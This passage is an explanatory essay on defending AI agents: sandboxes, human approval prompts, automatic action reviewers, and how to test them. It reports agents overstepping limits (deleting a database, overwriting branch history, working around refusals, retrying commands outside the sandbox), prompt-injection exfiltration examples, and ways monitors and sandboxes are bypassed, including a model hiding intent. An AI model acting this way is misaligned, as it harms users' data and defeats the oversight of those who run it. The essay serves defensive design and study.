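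The usual reply is that many tasks don't need all the capabilities at once. Sidik and Rokach's document-summarising session used one tool out of 15. A coding agent can research a problem on the web in a session with no private files, then write the code in another session with no web access. Octopus Deploy's *Sandboxing AI Agents* distinguishes local agents, which help one person with almost anything, from shared agents, which a company builds for a specific task. Octopus Deploy, which sells software for deploying such agents, argues that a shared agent's tools are ordinary web services that companies can secure with their existing methods.

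This reply is convincing for the shop because nearly every ticket requires only reading, looking up an order and choosing one of a few actions, and a person can handle the remaining tickets. LACUNA's results on simulated customer service also suggest that tight limits don't have to reduce the number of tasks an agent completes.

Separate sessions only help if hostile text doesn't move between them. A user might paste a web summary into the session that has private files, and a hidden instruction could come with it. An agent that saves notes for later can also carry such an instruction between sessions, without the user noticing. The shop's harness should either clear an agent's notes between sessions or treat them as untrusted.

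The reply is much weaker for a personal assistant. If a user asks an assistant to handle their inbox, strangers' messages are supposed to influence what it does. It may need the user's calendar and earlier correspondence to write answers, and it has to send them. A narrow form would remove most of the reason for having the assistant.

OpenAI has left this choice to users. Its Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT limits outgoing network requests that could carry private data to an attacker, although a hostile page can still distort an answer. Willison reports that Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said the mode isn't meant for everyone and removes some functionality. Most people will presumably leave it off. If an agent keeps all three properties, Meta's rule requires supervision, usually by a person who approves its actions beforehand.

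## Whether human approval still adds protection

Human approval protects the user only if the person approving notices when a request is wrong. Engineers disagree about how often people notice, and therefore about how many of an agent's actions should wait for approval.

The argument for requiring human approval is that technical limits can't check whether an action is what the user wants. Suppose a customer writes that a vase arrived broken and asks for another one before Saturday, but the support agent requests a refund. The order belongs to the customer and the amount is below the cap, so the gateway and the database both allow it. A reviewer who had read the ticket would spot the mistake.

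The argument against relying on human approval is that people who have to approve actions constantly stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced Claude Code's sandbox, proposes letting the agent work freely inside a boundary and requiring approval only when it needs to cross that boundary. OpenAI also gives approval fatigue as the reason for the sandbox in Codex.

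Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. That figure doesn't show how many of the eliminated prompts concerned harmful actions, or whether staff read the remaining 16% more carefully.

### How people answer prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless, because if 97 of every 100 requests are safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97. OpenAI reports that its automatic reviewer approves 99.1% of requests and counts this as a success.

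Users' other choices are more informative. The same people reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, though a rejection may only be a request for changes. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover every command that starts with `python`, which is practically the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

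Independent research supports this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe their own habits favorably, so actual review is probably less careful than these figures suggest.

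*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, and a few reports involved both problems. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Because the reports cover only accidents, they leave out cases where a prompt prevented one, so they can't show how much protection prompts give overall.

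### What reviewers catch

Measuring that protection requires showing people harmful requests and counting how many they refuse. Three studies from 2026 did this.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding task. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which a model reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused 6 that it allowed.

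*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless on their own. In its example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Injected text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so only someone who knows what went into the file can see the problem.

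The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt. Each person judged six harmful requests and six legitimate ones.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instructions and a full log too | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
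| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Better information helped a lot. The difference between the third and fourth rows is less certain, because the interval around the adjusted difference includes zero. The more informative prompts also took at least twice as long to answer as the short description, so they are practical only if there are few of them.

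In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who don't work in software supervised a simulated day of 18 actions by a personal assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the participants had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions.

People therefore caught between 13.6% and about 76% of harmful requests, depending on the study. The difference may be largely due to how rare those requests were. They made up half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study and more than a third in Yan's, so reviewers had good reason to keep reading. Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session, which is closer to ordinary use. However, Anthropic was promoting an alternative to manual approval, and its testers weren't risking anything of their own. Developers working on their own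 code may do better, since 76.6% of respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully.

Yan's result also complicates the argument about fatigue. In a second group, a model handled eight safe actions itself and asked participants about only ten, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, no more than the people who answered all 18 prompts. The session lasted about 11 minutes, so fatigue had little time to build. But some of the "overreach" was mild, such as buying travel insurance for $12 or phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and some participants may have liked the idea. In that case they were supplying a preference that nobody had written down, which is what supporters of human approval want.

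### The arithmetic of missed requests

Suppose an agent makes *N* requests, a share *h* of them is harmful, and the reviewer independently misses a share *m* of the harmful ones. On average, *N* × *h* × *m* harmful actions get through, and the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *hm*)^*N*. The following table assumes that one request in 1,000 is harmful and compares a careful reviewer with one who performs like Anthropic's testers.

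| Prompts | Harmful requests | Let through if the reviewer misses 10% | Let through if the reviewer misses 86.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 (10% chance of at least one) | 0.9 (58%) |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 (63%) | 8.6 (over 99%) |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10 (over 99%) | 86 (over 99%) |

A developer who answers 100 prompts each working day will answer 10,000 in about five months. By then, even a careful reviewer will probably have approved something harmful. An attacker can succeed more often than these figures suggest, because a request that fools a reviewer once may well fool the same reviewer again.

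Suppose a sandbox removes 84% of the 10,000 prompts, all for harmless actions. The ten harmful requests remain among the other 1,600. A reviewer who misses a fixed 10% of harmful requests still lets one through, so the sandbox saves a lot of review time but doesn't prevent any harm.

The argument from fatigue therefore depends on *m* rising with the number of prompts, and Anthropic found that it does. Its testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At those rates, a fresh reviewer would let through 8.3 of the ten harmful requests and a tired one 9.5. If the sandbox also blocked five of the ten outright, the fresh reviewer would let through only about four. On these figures, the better reason to replace prompts with boundaries is that a boundary can stop some harmful actions by itself, since making the reviewer more alert helps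 much less.

### Automatic review

Some actions, such as downloading a package from a new site, have to cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI and Anthropic now let a second model approve or reject most of these actions.

In OpenAI's version, Auto-review, Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox go to a separate reviewing agent, which considers the user's instructions, the security policy and the likely effect. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the result with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

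| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Refused, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Without Auto-review, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. In synthetic tests, its reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data.

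The separation matters because the main agent is trying to finish the task and may try to get around a refusal. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, each refusal includes an instruction not to pursue the same result through a workaround. Codex stops the current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

Claude Code's auto mode lets read-only tools and edits inside the project run, and sends most other actions, including shell commands, to a classifier, whether or not they cross the sandbox boundary. A quick first stage blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first one blocked. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff, the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls, compared with 8.5% for the first stage alone. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data and 17% of 52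 real overeager actions. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Even when error rates are low, most blocked calls can be harmless. If one call in 1,000 is harmful, then out of 10,000 calls auto mode would block about eight of the ten harmful ones and about 40 harmless ones. Sending every blocked call to a person would bring back some of the approval fatigue, so it makes sense to let the agent look for a safer method first. Auto mode prompts the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

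Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has since become the built-in default on every plan for terminal and VS Code sessions, and a project's own settings file can't turn it on.

#### What an automatic reviewer can miss

Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of a code branch. Automatic review is therefore weak at judging intent, the issue that supporters of human approval raise. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous, and recommends using the mode in an isolated environment.

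Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of risky actions in an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. The scenarios were harder than ordinary work, so the figure isn't an estimate of everyday risk. Many of the missed actions were file edits that never reached the classifier, so it couldn't block them. Auto-review has the same gap because it doesn't review the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intentions could stay inside the sandbox or write a request that looks innocent.

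The two companies also give their reviewers different information. OpenAI's reviewer gets tool outputs and some of the main agent's messages, which provide context but can also carry hostile text. Anthropic removes both from its classifier's input, so text from a malicious web page can't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier then can't always determine where a value came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123", for example, it may have looked up the ID or invented it.

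The Trajectory Labs test of prompt injection also covered Codex. Attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the reviewer appears to have stopped about 70% of the attacks that would have worked. OpenAI has since released a new version. No attacks succeeded against auto mode, but this is weaker evidence about the effect of Anthropic's classifier, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models without it.

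Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own modes, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

### Approving once or for a session

Many approval prompts repeat a question the user has already answered. OpenAI's Codex lets users approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. Claude Code offers a "don't ask again" option for shell commands.

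Both shortcuts go against NVIDIA's advice to ask for approval every time. If a developer once lets the agent edit `~/.zshrc` and the tool saves that approval, an injected instruction can later add malicious code to the same file.

The strongest objection to NVIDIA's rule of asking for approval each time is that a reviewer asked 50 times may click through every prompt and think about very few of them. If a tired reviewer catches only 5% of harmful requests, a fresh prompt each time is only slightly better than none. The rule makes sense only with the rest of NVIDIA's advice, which is to allow ordinary work in the project freely, block the most sensitive actions outright and leave approval for rare, unforeseen cases. Without those boundaries, the rule would lead reviewers to approve requests out of habit, which NVIDIA itself warns about.

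How much an approval covers probably matters more than how long it lasts. Letting the support agent fetch tracking pages from one courier for an afternoon is much like adding a temporary entry to an allowlist. Letting it use `send_email` for an afternoon would allow an attacker to choose the recipient through a malicious ticket. Hossain and colleagues tie each approval to the exact arguments the person saw and check again if those arguments change. Similarly, OpenAI's override for a refused action covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse the retry.

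Developers should also be careful about letting tools infer wider permission from past clicks. Salerno and colleagues point out that repeated approval may come from fatigue rather than a settled preference.

Asking users to write the rules in advance doesn't avoid the problem either. A third group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. This group blocked only about 40% of overreach, compared with 59.6% for people with no standing rules. Yan filled part of the group after random assignment had ended, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

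### Actions that still need a person

Supporters of automatic review would still have people review some actions. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and OpenAI still asks the user before Codex operates an application on the screen. By the same reasoning, a member of the shop's staff would review large refunds and deletions in the live database, since these are rare and hard to reverse.

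Some actions should be blocked even if the user approves them. For example, NVIDIA's ban on agents changing their own configuration files applies even if the user agrees, so the user has to edit them by hand. Auto mode has "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside the company, which its classifier should never allow. A user who wants to take such an action must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

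When a person does decide, they may need more choices than yes and no. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that also let the user edit an action before it runs or attach comments. Staff could then change the refund for the vase into a replacement, instead of refusing it and hoping the agent infers why. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared five commercial agents with 21 proposed permission systems and found sizable gaps in the agents' usability, transparency and user control.

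The remaining disagreement is about ordinary requests that cross a boundary, and an experiment could largely settle it. An independent group could randomly assign developers working on their own projects to manual approval, automatic review or both, and vary how many prompts they receive. It could use Anthropic's method of showing dangerous requests that never run, but make them as rare as they are in practice. Some should be obviously dangerous, and others wrong only because they don't match what the user wants, like the refund for the vase. The main result should be the number of harmful actions that would have run per 1,000 completed tasks, including actions inside the boundary that nobody reviews. The experiment should also report how many legitimate tasks failed. Comparing the group with both kinds of review to the group with only automatic review would show how much a person adds. In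 Anthropic's study, a person added 6 catches in 1,053 on clearly dangerous commands.

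## What sandboxes have and have not prevented in use

How much harm sandboxes prevent is even harder to measure. When the operating system refuses a write outside the workspace, the only trace is usually an error message, and the developer may never learn whether the write would have mattered. Failures leave clearer evidence, such as a deleted database or a stolen key, so most of the evidence is about what sandboxes miss. It can't establish how often sandboxes prevent harm, but it shows that they fail in several different ways, which need different remedies.

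### Damage inside the workspace

Even a sandbox that works perfectly lets an agent damage anything it is allowed to change. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents do this. The researchers built 716 tasks, each set in a small software project with source code, configuration files and a Git history, and ran 13 models on them. Each run used a fresh Docker container, where the model's commands actually changed the files. The researchers judged each run mainly by the commands the model executed and the state of the project afterwards.

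Every task contains a trap of one of three kinds. The percentages below are the shares of runs that caused harm.

| Source of the danger | Tasks | All 13 models | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions in a project file or tool result | 289 | 70.1% | 43.7% | 64.0% |
| No attacker, but a tempting and risky shortcut | 186 | 68.3% | 60.2% | 60.6% |
| A sign in the project that the requested action is unsafe there | 241 | 82.5% | 63.1% | 66.5% |

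In the second kind of task, a model might fix a permission error by giving every account on the machine full rights to the files, or reset a whole database when a small change would do. In the third, the user might ask for a database reset that would be routine in development, but a configuration file shows that the database is live.

Opus 4.6 resisted injected instructions much better than the other models, but did little better than GPT-5.4 when there was no attacker. Hu and colleagues attribute 47.7% of harmful runs to a misunderstanding of the task and 25.4% to following an injection. Training a model to resist attackers may therefore not prevent most of this harm. Greater skill doesn't reliably reduce harm either. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed at fewer tasks than the older DeepSeek-V3 but did harm in more runs (79.6%, compared with 72.4%).

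Overall, the harm rate ranged from 54.7% for Opus 4.6 to 84.7% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates leave out runs where the model failed at the task or refused without good reason. Across all its runs, Opus 4.6 caused harm in about 47%, finished safely in 31%, refused for a good reason in 8%, and failed or refused needlessly in the rest. The result doesn't seem to depend on one harness, because on a sample of 100 tasks, the average harm rate was between 67.8% and 70.5% with three harnesses.

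These figures are far too high as an estimate for ordinary work, because the researchers put a trap in every task. They also counted a run as harmful if the model only recommended an unsafe action. Both leading models have successors, which may do better.

Hu and colleagues used containers to make the runs repeatable and to protect everything outside them, and didn't try to restrict each task tightly. The 54.7% figure therefore doesn't measure how much harm a careful sandbox would let through. A closed network would have stopped data from leaving, and a read-only folder would have protected the files in it. But neither helps when the task is to change a database, where the useful protections are a disposable copy, a narrow stored procedure and a backup the agent can't reach.

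### What a model says and what it does

A model's words predict its actions poorly. In *SafeClawBench*, Tian, Zheng and colleagues (2026) wrote 600 attacks in six families, including injected instructions, poisoned memory and ambiguous requests. They tested each attack on five models under four sets of safety instructions, for a total of 12,000 combinations.

In one test, the model only wrote an answer, and a second model judged whether the first had gone along with the attack. In the other, the model had working tools connected to isolated stand-ins for files, email, a database and other services. Ordinary code then checked the stand-ins for harmful changes.

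Without extra safety instructions, the models went along with between 9.0% and 44.2% of the attacks in the written test. In the sandbox, 347 of the 12,000 runs caused harm. In 291 of those 347 runs, the model had passed the written version of the same attack.

The written test and the test with tools are separate calls to the model. Assuming that both counts cover the same 12,000 combinations, harm occurred in 2.9% of the cases that had passed the written test and 3.1% of those that had failed, so the written result was almost no help in predicting what the model would do once it had tools. Cases that had passed accounted for 84% of the harm because most answers passed the written test; the judge failed only 1,834.

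The sandbox's harm rate is far lower than SABER's, probably because the tests differ so much. SABER's agents worked through whole projects, and many of its traps involved no attacker. Neither rate is a good forecast for the support agent. The more useful lesson for the shop is to test its agent with working tools and check the database afterwards, because refusals in a chat window would be weak evidence of safety.

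The four sets of safety instructions were only text in the prompt. Tian and colleagues write that irreversible actions and tools that hold secrets still need access controls while the agent runs.

### When the sandbox does not start

Those controls can also be missing without anyone noticing. According to Anthropic, if Claude Code's Bash sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. The ordinary permission rules should still apply, but the operating system doesn't enforce the sandbox's limits on what an approved command can reach.

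On Linux, the sandbox needs two packages, bubblewrap and socat, which the user may not have installed. Ubuntu 24.04 and later also block bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs until an administrator adds an exception. A developer who copies working settings to a new laptop could therefore lose the protection those settings describe.

GitLab's agents have the same weakness on the company's build machines. They rely on Anthropic's sandbox software, and GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* explains that if the software is missing or lacks the privileges it needs, the job runs without it and leaves a warning in the log. The rules about permitted domains then no longer apply, even though the job may run normally.

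Continuing when a package is missing is the wrong default for a security control, because it reverses the principle of fail-safe defaults and people are unlikely to read the log of a job that succeeded. It is a reasonable choice for a tool that people use for convenience, since a missing package would otherwise stop all work.

Both companies now let an administrator make the failure stop the work. Anthropic's example for organizations is:

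```
"sandbox": {
  "enabled": true,
  "failIfUnavailable": true,
  "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
}
```

The second setting prevents Claude Code from starting if the sandbox can't start. The third makes Claude Code ignore a parameter called `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`. When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may retry it with this parameter, which runs the command outside the sandbox. The user normally has to approve the retry, but people who approve nearly everything will probably approve this too.

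Even then, developers can let some commands run outside the sandbox. Anthropic suggests listing commands this way for programs that don't work inside it, such as `docker`. Developers can always add to the list, and administrators cannot lock it.

GitLab added its equivalent in version 19.6. An administrator can require the sandbox for every project in a group, and a job then fails if the sandbox can't start. But the requirement only checks for a command named `srt`. A project that supplies its own container image or setup script decides which program has that name, so GitLab says the setting can't guarantee isolation for those projects.

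### Boundaries that are too wide

A sandbox can also start correctly but permit too much. GitLab projects can turn on a list of recommended domains, which is off by default. Most of its more than 100 entries are sources of software packages, but it also includes `gist.github.com`, where anyone can post text, and every storage area in Amazon's S3 service, including those that belong to strangers. GitLab warns that an agent could use these domains to send data out.

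A fixed list of approved services may protect less against an agent than against ordinary software. InfoQ (2026) points out that each approved service becomes part of what an attacker can exploit, and that an agent can reason about how to misuse it. An ordinary program only downloads packages from a package registry, but an agent that can't get what it needs may look for another way to use the registry.

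Some sandboxes take effect only after other code has run. A GitLab project can define a setup script that installs packages before the agent begins. According to GitLab, this script runs before the sandbox applies and can access every variable in the environment, including the access token of the user who started the job. Anyone who can edit the script can therefore affect what runs with a colleague's token. GitLab recommends that a security reviewer approve every change to the script, and it reads the script only from the project's main branch, so an agent can't change it just by editing its working copy.

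Credentials often get into the sandbox too, as when Claude Code's shell commands inherit environment variables that contain them. OpenAI warns that agent-written code can read the key that connects an execution environment to Codex, and it limits the damage by giving that key no other rights. This is a good fallback when a key has to be inside the sandbox.

Docker instead keeps the private keys that developers use to log in to other machines outside its sandbox, which is a microVM. If the developer is running an SSH agent, a small program that holds these keys and signs login requests, Docker makes it available inside the sandbox. The coding agent can't copy a key but can still request signatures, so it may be able to log in wherever the developer can. This is safer than exposing the keys themselves, because a stolen key would keep working after the session. But a developer who wants to keep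 the coding agent on one machine would need to leave SSH agent forwarding off.

### Trusted programs outside the sandbox

The sandbox restricts the agent's process, but not what other people and programs later do with the files the agent leaves behind. In OpenAI's example of the altered Prettier formatter, the agent writes to a permitted folder and the editor is allowed to run the formatter outside the sandbox, so no part of the boundary fails.

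The support agent could cause something similar even if the staff's computers had no programming tools. `run_python` writes `totals.csv`, and an employee opens it in a spreadsheet program. If a malicious ticket got a formula into a cell, the program might evaluate it with the employee's access.

Stronger isolation of the process does little about this. Even in Docker's microVM, the agent works on the developer's project through a folder shared with the host. The agent can also write to an optional second folder, which holds skills that persist between sessions. Instructions planted there could reach a later session that has different permissions. The developer can also connect programs that run outside the microVM. Docker's *Security model* warns that a local MCP server that starts a process on the host runs with the host's permissions.

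NVIDIA's advice to sandbox the entire code editor would help, but developers would lose some of the convenience of a local agent. A less disruptive method is to treat the agent's output as an untrusted contribution. The agent works on a copy, a person reviews the changed source files, and a build system downloads fresh copies of the packages instead of reusing the agent's folder. The altered formatter would then never reach the developer's editor. For the shop's spreadsheet, ordinary code can check that every cell in the total column is a number.

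### Flaws in the boundary itself

Sometimes a narrow boundary is in place, but the software that enforces it has a bug. Red Hat (2026) describes a Linux kernel vulnerability, CVE-2026-31431, that a process without special privileges can exploit reliably with a very short script. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lists it among the vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use.

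A kernel flaw like this threatens containers and sandboxes built on bubblewrap, because both share the host's kernel. An attacker who exploits it inside a microVM still has to get past the software that runs the virtual machine. Updating the kernel removes this flaw but does not protect against flaws discovered later.

Researchers also test whether agents can break out of containers, often by giving them one with a known weakness. Developers of the most capable models run related tests of hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards reduced. An escape in such a test is a serious warning about what a model could do, but it is weak evidence of how often an agent would attempt one in an ordinary coding session.

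Red Hat also describes attacks that trick agents in automated build systems into leaking secrets, and says that no single sandbox technology handles both those attacks and the kernel flaw. Red Hat sells a platform for combining several layers, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound. An agent running on a separate kernel can still post a password to a permitted site, and a strict network proxy doesn't fix the kernel flaw.

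### Grading the strength of a sandbox

People use the word "sandbox" for all of these arrangements, which makes products hard to compare. georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a blog post that introduces an open scoring scheme, divides sandboxing into seven layers:

- isolation of the running code
- limits on processor time, memory and disk space
- the file system
- the network
- credentials
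- control over what the agent does with its access
- logging

Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4, based on how hard the limit is to bypass:

| Score | Kind of limit | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing restricts the agent | An ordinary process with the user's full rights |
| 1 | Cooperative | The process can simply ignore the limit | A proxy address in an environment variable |
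| 2 | Enforced by software | Another program applies the limit | A proxy that all traffic has to pass through |
| 3 | Enforced by the kernel | The process can't undo the limit | Seatbelt on macOS |
| 4 | Structural | The thing to attack isn't there | A machine with no network device |

A separate score from 0 to 3 measures how precise the control is. A machine with no network device scores 4 for strength but only 1 for precision, since the network is either on or off. The shop needs both scores because a support agent that has to reach three couriers can't use the strongest network limit.

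An overall grade would mislead because a product's scores can vary widely between categories. E2B, which runs agents' code in microVMs, gets 4 for isolation of the code and 2 for the network. It gets only 1 for credentials because secrets are environment variables that the agent can read. Claude Code gets 3 each for isolation, files and the network, and also 1 for credentials. The post calls the common combination of a strong virtual machine, an open network and unprotected credentials "a false sense of security".

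The scores need some caution because the scheme is a first version still awaiting review by others. aliathiullah's *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* gives fuller scoring rules, including one that caps a layer at 1 if there is an escape hatch. Claude Code's option to retry a command outside the sandbox looks like an escape hatch, at least with the default settings, yet its layers keep their scores of 3. Perhaps the scorers assumed that an administrator had disabled this option, or that the user's approval was enough.

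The method for combining products is also optimistic. It takes the higher score at each layer, so two products with complementary strengths look strong throughout. The combined score is valid only if every action passes through both products. For example, a credential proxy with a high score does not protect a key that the agent can also read from a file.

The scoring rules separate four levels of evidence: hands-on testing, source code, documentation, and inference from sources such as marketing pages. A score based on documentation counts as preliminary, and the rules recommend hands-on checks for scores of 3 or more. A careful buyer would look at the evidence level before the score.

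### Testing a sandbox

The shop can do its own hands-on testing in an afternoon. The method is to attempt things that the sandbox should forbid, confirm that they fail, and then disable the sandbox and confirm that the job stops. For `run_python`, the shop could place a fake key in the home folder, set up a small web server of its own that isn't on the allowlist, and run these tests:

| Attempt | Correct result | Evidence from outside the sandbox |
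|---|---|---|
| Write a file in the work folder | Works | The file is there |
| Write a file in the home folder | Fails | The home folder hasn't changed |
| Read the fake key | Fails | The script's output doesn't contain it |
| Contact the test server | Fails | The server's log has no request |
| Start a second program that repeats the last three attempts | Fails | The same checks |
| Run the job with the sandbox software removed | The job stops before the script runs | No output at all |

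The sandbox in the earlier `bwrap` example would fail the third test because it makes the whole file system readable. Testing with a fake key reveals this without exposing a real one.

The first test is a control. If the script can't do anything because Python is missing, all the forbidden attempts will fail too, and the sandbox will seem to have blocked them. Similarly, the shop should first contact the test server from outside the sandbox to make sure it is running.

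Tests of a sandbox should use a fixed script, rather than the model, to attempt actions the sandbox is meant to block. If an agent is asked to read a secret key and declines, the test doesn't show whether the sandbox would have stopped it. The script still has to start through the agent's normal harness, because the same command typed by a developer in a terminal may run under different limits. GitLab suggests a similar test for its own platform, in which a job prints evidence of what it could reach.

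In Claude Code, the built-in Read tool may still open a file that a shell command was blocked from reading, so each tool needs its own test. The shop should also test its MCP servers and any setup script.

The last row of the table describes a test for the fail-open defaults. People are likely to skip this test because everything already appears to work. A GitLab administrator could run a job from an image without the sandbox software and check that the job fails. A project with its own image can supply its own `srt` command, so each of those projects needs a separate check.

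The results also become outdated, because an operating system upgrade, a new container image or a newly approved domain can change what the agent can reach. The shop should therefore rerun the tests automatically after each change. The tests will find missing and overly wide boundaries but not an unknown kernel flaw, and they don't measure what a determined attacker could do with the permitted tools.

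### Better settings or stronger isolation

Engineers who think poor configuration is the real problem have a good case. Attackers can exploit the missing packages, readable keys and broad lists of domains described above without a sophisticated technique. Moving from a container to a microVM protects against kernel flaws, but attackers still have an easier way in if the developer keeps an open network and a password in an environment variable. Correcting the settings also has few drawbacks, whereas stronger isolation can take away tools that developers need.

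The opposing view is that settings written for ordinary programs won't contain capable agents. Unlike a build script, an agent may respond to a failed request by trying another tool, address or credential, and newer models are better at this. If an agent could find and exploit a kernel flaw by itself, careful settings on a shared kernel would no longer be enough. NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel partly for this reason.

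These views conflict less than they seem to, because a persistent agent also makes bad configuration more dangerous. A stuck agent might find in minutes an extra allowed domain that ordinary software might not use for years. So a developer with limited time should fix the settings first and confirm them with tests. Stronger isolation should come next if the agent runs code influenced by strangers, if one machine serves several customers, or if nobody is monitoring the agent. The shop's agent runs code influenced by strangers on every ticket, and using a microVM for `run_python` would cause the shop very little inconvenience.

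The disagreement is sharper for coding agents on laptops, where using a separate machine means giving up local tools. The choice there depends on how likely an agent is to attack the kernel in an ordinary session, which tests with reduced safeguards can't measure. It would help more if companies published how many actions their sandboxes blocked in normal use and how many of those would have caused harm.

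### Agents whose tools are web services

A third group considers this argument irrelevant to many business agents. If an agent never runs code and only calls services for orders, email and payments, a process sandbox has little to confine. The harness makes each call over the network with a valid credential, and any harm happens on someone else's server. Help Net Security says more generally that containers and microVMs can limit what an agent reaches but don't control how it uses a tool it already has.

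Under the taxonomy's scoring rules, too, isolating the agent's code doesn't protect remote resources, and deleting something on a remote service is a problem for the network and action layers.

The argument holds only while the agent has access to nothing but those services. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database also worked through a web service, but it first found a token on the user's machine. A sandbox that hid the token, or blocked connections to the hosting provider, could have stopped it. Many agents are later given a shell or a code tool for tasks such as adding up a spreadsheet, and the harness can have bugs that let an attacker run code through a ticket.

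The shop's `run_python` tool needs a tight process sandbox. Its other five tools depend mainly on the policy gateway, the database role and the couriers' account permissions. If the shop removed `run_python`, it could reasonably spend less effort on isolation, but it should still run the harness under an account that can read only what the other five tools need.
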